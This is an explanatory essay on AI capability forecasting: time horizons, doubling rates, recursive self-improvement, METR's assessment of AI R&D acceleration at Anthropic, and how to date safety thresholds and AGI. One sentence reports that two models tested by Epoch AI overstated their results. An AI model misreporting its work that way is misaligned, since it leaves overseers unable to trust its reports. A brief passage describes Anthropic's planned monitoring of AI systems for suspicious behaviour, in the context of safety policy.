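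People's success falls more slowly with task length than a constant error rate would predict, as Ord had noticed in 2025. At a constant error rate, a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half would drop to about 0.4% at twelve hours, but the testers still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at repairing earlier mistakes. The curve also combines strong and weak workers, which flattens it just as combining easy and hard tasks does.

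An AI could therefore surpass people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. Its success rate would only need to start at least as high as theirs and fall no faster. This is much easier than never falling below 50%, and when AI achieves it depends heavily on how well people do. On the curves METR fitted in 2025, GPT-5 was more reliable than the human testers on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was almost parallel to the human one and crossed it at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If people could do the longest tasks a little more than twice as reliably as METR's testers did, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would fall to 36 minutes. Neither number is a sensible estimate of what the model can do, but the gap between them shows how little anyone can conclude from such a comparison until METR has better data on people.

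The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. When METR compared its outside contractors with the staff who maintained one of its own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. METR measures task length by the time outsiders take, so a horizon of 16 hours might correspond to one to three hours of work by an employee who knows the code well.

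For very long tasks, the time a human needs becomes hard to define. METR calculates it from successful attempts only, which is reasonable when most competent people succeed. The mathematician Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many others had tried and failed, so it would be misleading to call the proof a seven-year task for mathematicians. If METR included such tasks, an AI with a 50% horizon of ten years might be far more reliable than any person. Longer tasks are also more likely to contain an ambiguity or a fault that makes them impossible, which would keep even a perfect worker's success rate below 100%.

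It is also unclear what an AI with a three-year horizon could do in an office. METR points out that its tasks involve no conversation with a manager or colleagues, whereas most projects that last for months require people to work together. METR's tests can't show whether such an AI could do a three-year project entirely alone or only with the feedback that an employee usually gets.

### How long the doublings take

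Because AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to match people, the time it takes to reach a long but finite one matters more. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, which is close to the recent rate, and each doubling after that takes d times as long as the one before. If d is less than 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

months to an infinite horizon = 4 + 4d + 4d² + … = 4 ÷ (1 − d)

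Growth is exponential if d is 1 and slows down if d is more than 1. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours. In the table, a month of work is 167 hours, a year is 2,000 and a career is 80,000.

| Horizon | d = 0.85 | d = 0.92 | d = 1 | d = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work | 11 months | 12 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| A year of work | 18 months | 22 months | 28 months | 35 months |
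| A career | 23 months | 32 months | 49 months | 79 months |
| Infinite | 27 months | 50 months | never | never |

The value of d hardly affects when AI reaches a one-month horizon, but a career-length horizon could take about two years or about six and a half, depending on d. An infinite horizon is the only one that AI might never reach, depending on d. Even in the last column, where each doubling takes longer than the one before and the horizon never becomes infinite, AI reaches career-length tasks in under seven years.

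The figures in the table are for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most employers. Under Ord's original model, an AI with a 50% horizon of 80,000 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 1,160 hours, or seven months of work. Under METR's or Hamilton's curve, the 99% horizon would be much shorter. The gap between the 50% and 99% horizons matters far more to an employer than whether the 50% horizon is 80,000 hours or infinite.

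Existing measurements can't determine d. METR found that exponential growth fitted better than a blow-up, but only for models released up to March 2025. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) later fitted four shapes of growth, including exponential growth, curves that bend upwards and one that levels off, and all four fitted the data equally well. The 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 with exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with one of the upward-bending curves.

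Three invented paths, all starting at a horizon of 16 hours, show why this is hard. In the first column, the error rate falls towards a floor of 0.1% per hour, and the part above the floor halves every four months. In the middle column, the horizon doubles every four months. In the last column, d is 0.92.

| Years from now | Approaching a ceiling | Steady doubling | Heading for a blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
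| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 1 | 110 hours | 128 hours | 157 hours |
| 2 | 417 hours | 1,024 hours | 3,700 hours |
| 3 | 640 hours | 8,192 hours | 631,000 hours |
| 4 | 686 hours | 65,536 hours | 6.7 trillion hours |

After a year, the largest horizon among the paths is less than one and a half times the smallest. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so an observer could not tell the paths apart by then. After two years, they would be easy to tell apart if METR had tasks long enough to measure them. Until then, seeing no slowdown is only weak evidence against a ceiling.

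### Why the AI Futures Project looked beyond horizons

Much depends on d in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The original version used METR's horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive, defined as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The tables above apply d to months, but the model applies it to effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If d is 0.92, each doubling of the horizon requires 8% less growth in effective compute than the one before. How many months that takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. A shortage of money or chips could therefore slow the doublings even if d is below 1, and AI that helps with research could speed them up even if d is exactly 1.

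Changing d can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival anywhere from 2028 to 2050, according to METR, and there is little data for estimating d. Changing it had a similar effect on later milestones. With the original default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from 2034 to after 2045.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He expects the horizon to become infinite eventually, but thinks one year would be enough to automate coding. At four months per doubling, this change brings his forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by only about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland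 shortened his to four and a half.

In August 2026, the group added two other ways of estimating the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. The forecasts also depended heavily on how much faster than exponentially the horizon would grow, and people disagreed strongly about this.

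One of the new methods uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks the amount above 1. In Kokotajlo's median estimates, uplift was 2, the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Lifland and colleagues also expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but the date depends on this much less because the target is known and only about four doublings away.

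All three methods gave fairly similar dates, which surprised the group and made its members a little more confident. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

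## What happens to the curve when AI does AI research

Forecasters care about coding uplift because AI speeds up the engineers who build it. They then produce better AI sooner, which speeds them up further. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement* (RSI). Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion assumed that the loop would strengthen with every turn. It could also weaken, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each later one takes more work. A short equation from the economics of research separates the two cases.

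### The feedback loop as an equation

Let A stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company gets out of a given number of chips. How fast A grows depends on how much research effort goes into it and on how hard the remaining improvements are to find:

growth rate of A = constant × effort^λ ÷ A^β

λ is the return to added effort. If λ is 1, twice as much research makes A grow twice as fast. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort yields half as much growth each time A doubles.

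While people do the research, effort depends on how many of them a company hires. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in step with A, because software that is twice as good amounts to twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of effort gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The outcome therefore depends on the ratio r = λ ÷ β. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, growth slows but never stops.

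Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. With r at 1.3, each doubling takes 2^(−0.3), or 81%, as long as the one before. All the doublings together take 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times as long as the first, so A goes to infinity after about 32 months. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The table shows how long A takes to reach various multiples of its starting level.

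| Level of A | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 22 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| 32 times | 47 months | 30 months | 21 months |
| 1,024 times | 182 months | 60 months | 28 months |
| Infinite | never | never | 32 months |

The curve for r = 1.3 has no jump. A passes through every level on the way up, and its growth speeds up gradually. Outsiders would see steps, because companies release models only now and then. With a release every two months, the first new model would be about 0.3 doublings better than its predecessor. The one in month 28 would be two doublings better, which is a year of progress at the starting rate. A step worth many years would appear only in the last two months before the blow-up, where the equation is unreliable because no program can be infinitely efficient.

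The ratio r determines only whether doublings get shorter or longer, not by how much. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.65 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.3, but each doubling is only 10% shorter than the last and the blow-up takes five years instead of 32 months.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the history of a piece of software. If research effort and software quality have both grown exponentially for a long time, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubled every twelve months and quality doubled every ten months, r would be 1.2.

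Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI made such estimates in 2024. They got about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good public records. Most of their estimates for other software were above 1 but much less certain. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They thought there was about a 60% chance that AI doing AI research would squeeze more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze more than ten years into one.

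The range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both progress that quickly fizzles out and a very rapid explosion, so the median of 1.2 deserves little weight. r should also eventually fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, so an explosion could start with r above 1 and end when r drops below 1.

### Chips, experiments and the work left to people

The equation assumes that better software can replace everything else that goes into research. But most ideas about AI need testing, and tests need chips and time. Suppose a research project takes 30 days, with 20 spent thinking and programming and 10 spent waiting for experiments to run. An AI that thinks and programs ten times as fast as a person cuts the project to 12 days. An AI a hundred times as fast cuts it to 10.2 days. The project can't take less than 10 days unless the AI also learns more from fewer or smaller experiments,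 as good researchers do.

A shortage of chips therefore lowers λ, but researchers disagree about how much. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), studied data from four AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model implied that laboratories can easily make up for scarce chips with more research work. When they accounted for experiments having to get bigger as the best models do, the results instead implied that extra research work is worth little without extra chips. The data are too limited to settle which model is right.

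Tasks that still need people limit research just as slow experiments do. This limit rises each time AI takes over another task, so progress can speed up for a while during automation whatever the value of r.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far along the loop already is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and held about fifteen interviews.

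METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The measurement behind this judgement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

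| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |

The figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year.

METR mentions two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that the competitors' models looked better than they were. In that case, 1.9 may be about right.

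Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's number is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With the unreleased models included, the data look like a steeper slope and can no longer be read as a single step. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read that way, with the step at Claude Mythos Preview and progress before and after it at the old rate. A smooth but accelerating takeoff would produce a steeper slope like this, although a few models from one company can't establish it.

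METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration today, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

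METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that limits on algorithms, data, or chips for training or experiments would halt progress within twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going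 faster.

McCandlish's reason applies much less to confidential disclosure than to publication. Byrne (2026), who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, made this point in a letter to Anthropic on 4 December. The company had just declined to give the committee the full text, and he asked for a confidential copy within a week.

### Staff surveys and lines of code

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR estimates for overall progress. In informal polls on the company's internal Slack, users of its best unreleased model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported half that figure with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because individual gains aren't the same as gains for the whole company.

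Others had raised similar doubts about earlier surveys. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked exactly what people had been asked and how long they had spent answering. In May 2026, reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their own productivity. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The models have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think people have become much better at judging their own speed.

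Code output is easier to measure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A July note by METR (2026) estimates how much more productive this could make researchers. If they used to spend half their time coding, and eight times as much code means eight times as much coding work, then by a standard economic formula each researcher becomes 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Other assumptions give between 2.3 and 2.9. However, AI might write twice as much code as a person would for the same result. The true increase in coding work would then be fourfold, and researchers would be only twice as productive.

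None of these figures measures AI progress, which also depends on chips. Suppose research work and chips contribute equally to progress and combine the way coding and other work do in METR's formula. If researchers became 2.8 times as productive, progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast, which fits METR's overall estimate. The twelvefold gain from the polls would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

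### What other companies report

Google DeepMind has reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt in October 2026, its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Something may have changed within those few weeks, or he may have been using the term more loosely than the report did.

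OpenAI's own capability index has been rising by 16.4 points a year, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, though over the same year OpenAI's agents got much better at doing on their own the tasks its researchers do. Companies build these indexes differently, so comparisons between them are rough, but neither Google's figures nor OpenAI's show anything like the doubling at Anthropic.

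The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute faster progress to higher spending. The companies do have more to spend. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of eight times a year in early 2026. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff.

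Better AI also earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. This feedback loop should be slower than the one in the equation, because a company can put a better model to work on research the day it finishes training, whereas a data centre takes a long time to build. It also depends on customers and investors, so it could stall for reasons unrelated to how good AI is at research.

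### Why faster progress does not reveal r

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and AI is the main cause, r could still be below 1. The equation for r describes a world where AI does all the research. Today AI is still taking over tasks from people, and that shift alone raises the growth rate.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so that r is 0.7 and the loop eventually weakens. Software has been doubling every six months, and then AI takes over all the research and does ten times as much of it as people did. The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. It then falls, returning to its old level after almost eight doublings. But the first year still brings as much progress as about 32 months at the old rate. Someone watching at the time might easily mistake this dramatic acceleration for the start of an explosion.

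So even if r is below 1, progress could be extraordinarily fast for a year, but growth would not keep accelerating once AI had no more research tasks to take over. To measure r, observers would have to wait until AI's share of the research stopped rising and then see whether the growth rate still went up.

AI's share of AI research is rising fast. Anthropic has begun to rate how much of its AI research work is automated, on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4, AI leads the work and can do most of a task from a general instruction, with people overseeing it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but no area had reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that companies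 have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work has its own risks.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR's report came out, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

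In August, Kokotajlo, who expected these systems soonest, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to what METR's two numbers imply, since 80% of one doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. By their reckoning, the real world is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. (The scenario's figure of one and a half times for early 2026 sounds almost as high, but it covers software alone, whereas 1.7 covers AI progress as a whole.)

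They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. One method uses "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation ratings | late 2027 |
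| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| The August model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the forecast dates earlier. The straight line for research taste reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 just by continuing at the recent pace. None of the methods includes a jump, so the forecast is a smooth takeoff that is fast enough to look abrupt to anyone who isn't following closely.

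The agreement among the dates is less impressive than it looks in the table. Several methods use data from the same company. The productivity gains are self-reported, a kind of evidence METR considers very weak, and Lifland and colleagues admit that these reports may be too optimistic. The date from Davidson's model assumes that r is high enough for software improvements alone to sustain an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

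The February 2027 date is the most fragile. To get it, the group ran its August model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. The forecast therefore depends on rare runs of a model that had just been badly wrong. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later, because the speed-up was growing more slowly in the remaining runs. Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis of why the model failed as highly preliminary.

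Anthropic's automation ratings are consistent with very different forecasts. The share of work that AI leads rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. Another 25-point rise over the next six months would bring it to 51% in February 2027, but if the share follows an S-curve, as most test scores do, it will reach about 92% by then. Both curves fit the two published points exactly. Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated the same data and projected that AI would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic has no data on the last stage, from leading the work to doing it alone, because nothing has reached it.

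### What the sceptics reply

The first reason to doubt the forecasts is that the 1.7 figure may be too high. METR considered an overall speed-up of 1.3 plausible. If 80% of that came from AI, the AI-driven part would be 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. The same calculation with the estimate for all developers, 1.4, gives about 1.3. Either would be much less surprising than 1.7. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

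METR lists several reasons why its estimate may be too high. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, other causes may have contributed more than METR thinks, and the index concentrates on tasks whose results a computer can check. Progress on such tasks could slow if the gains from expanding reinforcement learning fade, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts.

METR also has good reasons for thinking the estimate is too low. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects. Further automation could also speed up progress before anyone measures the change. Zvi thinks people who were surprised by the report had ignored what the companies were already saying, and that its conclusions agree with most other evidence. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the most about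 their own progress and also have reasons to present it as fast.

A more direct reply is that AI can speed up programmers without coming up with new ideas. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested this by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results.

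AI that fails at this can still speed up research by programming and running experiments while people supply the ideas, which is roughly how METR describes work at Anthropic. But the failure means that the loop still needed people for a very important step when those two models were current. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores can't show whether AI is getting better at finding such methods on its own.

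## Why it is hard to say when a threshold has been passed

Many rules about AI take effect when AI reaches a certain level of capability. A company may promise stricter security once its models can do its researchers' work, or sign a contract whose terms change when somebody builds artificial general intelligence. The date would be clear in a hard takeoff, because a system far more capable than its predecessor would pass most thresholds on the day its developers finished it. In a smooth takeoff there may be no clear date, just as there is no agreed date when a machine passed the Turing test. In 2026 Anthropic had this problem with a threshold in its own safety policy.

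### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it makes, or expects to make, two years' worth of progress in one year.

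Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions for this doubling. Anthropic has to compare its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The wording is recent, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since its previous report.

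The factor of two refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the two differ. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.) AI improves through more training compute and better software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Software research also needs chips for experiments, so researchers' productivity has to increase by a larger factor, perhaps four to nine. Someone who took a doubling of productivity as the threshold would therefore announce it far too early.

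In the public version of its August report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident about this than before. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was vaguer still, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two.

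METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

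The statements that followed came within nine days of one another.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review | plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | apparently already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
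| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment to the prospectus | met, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the second amendment names no future models and gives neither a size nor a date for the acceleration Anthropic expects. Outsiders can't work these out, because Anthropic removed forecasts for future models, among other things, from METR's public assessment. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, but nobody can say on which day, if any, its progress became twice as fast.

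### When the error is larger than the gap

The July indicator was 1.97, just below the threshold of two. METR's main benchmark estimate, made in October, was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the July figure was about as uncertain, the chance that the true factor was above two was roughly 46%, or somewhat less if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high. A reading of 2.03 would have raised the chance to about 54%, and Anthropic might then have publicly answered yes instead of no on almost the same evidence.

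The interval also understates the uncertainty, because it covers errors in the models' scores but not in METR's assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fit the data about equally well.

Suppose, for example, that the true factor rises by 0.1 a month, and a company can measure it to within 0.5 either way. The company can be confident that the factor is below two until its reading reaches 1.5, and confident that it is above two once the reading passes 2.5, about ten months later. Progress is about twice as fast as before during those months, so AI advances about as much as it would have in twenty months at the old rate before anyone can be sure that the threshold has been passed.

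If the factor had jumped from 1.2 to 3 instead, everyone would have agreed on the month, even with the same crude measurement. The reading would have been at most 1.7 before the jump and at least 2.5 after it.

A company also needs several models to see that progress has sped up, and by then the research behind them is long finished. Anthropic told investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

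Whether progress has doubled depends on the baseline as well as the measurement. If a company's models gain 20 points a year on some index, that is twice an earlier rate of 10 points but only 1.7 times an earlier rate of 12. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period, but the period METR used as its baseline may have been unusually slow. A doubling relative to METR's baseline therefore might not count as a doubling under the policy.

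Whether the threshold has been passed also depends on how the policy treats causes. The policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. If it required AI alone to double the pace, Anthropic would still be some way from the threshold, because METR's estimates would put the factor at about 1.7.

### Rules that can cope with an uncertain date

A rule could apply as soon as the plausible range includes two, even if the best estimate is still lower. In the invented example, the company would have to act when its reading reached 1.5, about five months earlier than under the usual rule. In effect, it would have to show that it was still below the threshold to put off the safeguards. Companies with imprecise measurements would have to act first, which would encourage them to measure better, but also to exaggerate their precision.

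Alternatively, the rule could set a lower trigger, for example by requiring work on safeguards to start at a factor of 1.5 and finish before the factor reaches two. The date of the trigger would be just as uncertain, but a mistake of a few months would do less harm. Earlier in the year, METR made a related objection to Anthropic's February risk report, saying it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. METR recommended reporting more leading indicators.

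The words "or expects" in Anthropic's policy also allow early action, and Anthropic used them that way in November. Acting early is better than waiting for a benchmark trend that everyone accepts. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and a company that wanted to delay action could forecast less progress.

Using several indicators would shorten the period of doubt. In the example, averaging two equally good indicators with unrelated errors would reduce the margin from 0.5 to about 0.35 and the undecided period from ten months to seven. Averaging four would reduce the period to five months. Anthropic has begun to provide more indicators and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, plans to publish regular figures such as the share of research that Claude leads. But the errors in one company's indicators are probably related, because they describe the same models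 and staff. Comparing companies would help, but Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' published thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify that a company has crossed one. The paper proposes common thresholds.

The date would matter less if safeguards were added in stages as AI improved. Much of what Anthropic plans for this threshold could be added this way. It wants to record all critical activity in AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. A company can extend this kind of monitoring one team at a time. Other measures are harder to introduce gradually, because they would put a company at a disadvantage unless its competitors adopted them too. Anthropic's policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which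 the company says it can't commit to following alone.

### What counts as general AI

Anthropic's threshold includes a number, but people don't agree on what to measure to decide when AI is "general" or "human-level", which they have argued about for much longer. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. METR argued for an infinite time horizon using a stricter definition, in which AGI can do every task that human experts can do.

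Two founders of DeepMind disagree as well. Shane Legg uses the term "Minimal AGI" for AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Digg reported in November 2026 that he put the chance of this before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass that test. According to The Free Press Journal in October, Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. If both men are right, AGI will exist by Legg's definition a year or two before it exists by Hassabis's.

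AI's uneven abilities make every definition harder to apply. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in 2026 AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. That same year, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed at more than half of its freelance projects. Whether this counts as human-level depends on which people AI is compared with, and on which tasks. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) proposes five levels instead of a single threshold, from slightly better than an unskilled person to better than everyone. The levels describe gradual progress more accurately, but the date at which AI reaches each one can still be disputed.

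A contract can get around the problem by appointing someone to decide. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Similarly, people mature gradually and at different ages, but the law makes them adults on a particular birthday because courts and banks need a date. A panel's verdict would be useful for similar reasons, even if the AI had not changed that week.

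### Whether people keep raising the bar

People often complain that whenever AI passes a test of intelligence, others decide that the test never measured intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked in the 1970s that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If the complaint is fair, people will never agree on when AGI arrived, because they will change the definition each time AI gets close to meeting it.

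The usual reply is that the earlier tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. Hofstadter, for example, speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue then beat the world champion and could do nothing except play chess. This showed that chess does not require general intelligence, so it was reasonable to stop using it as a test. Short conversations with untrained judges are a poor test for the same reason.

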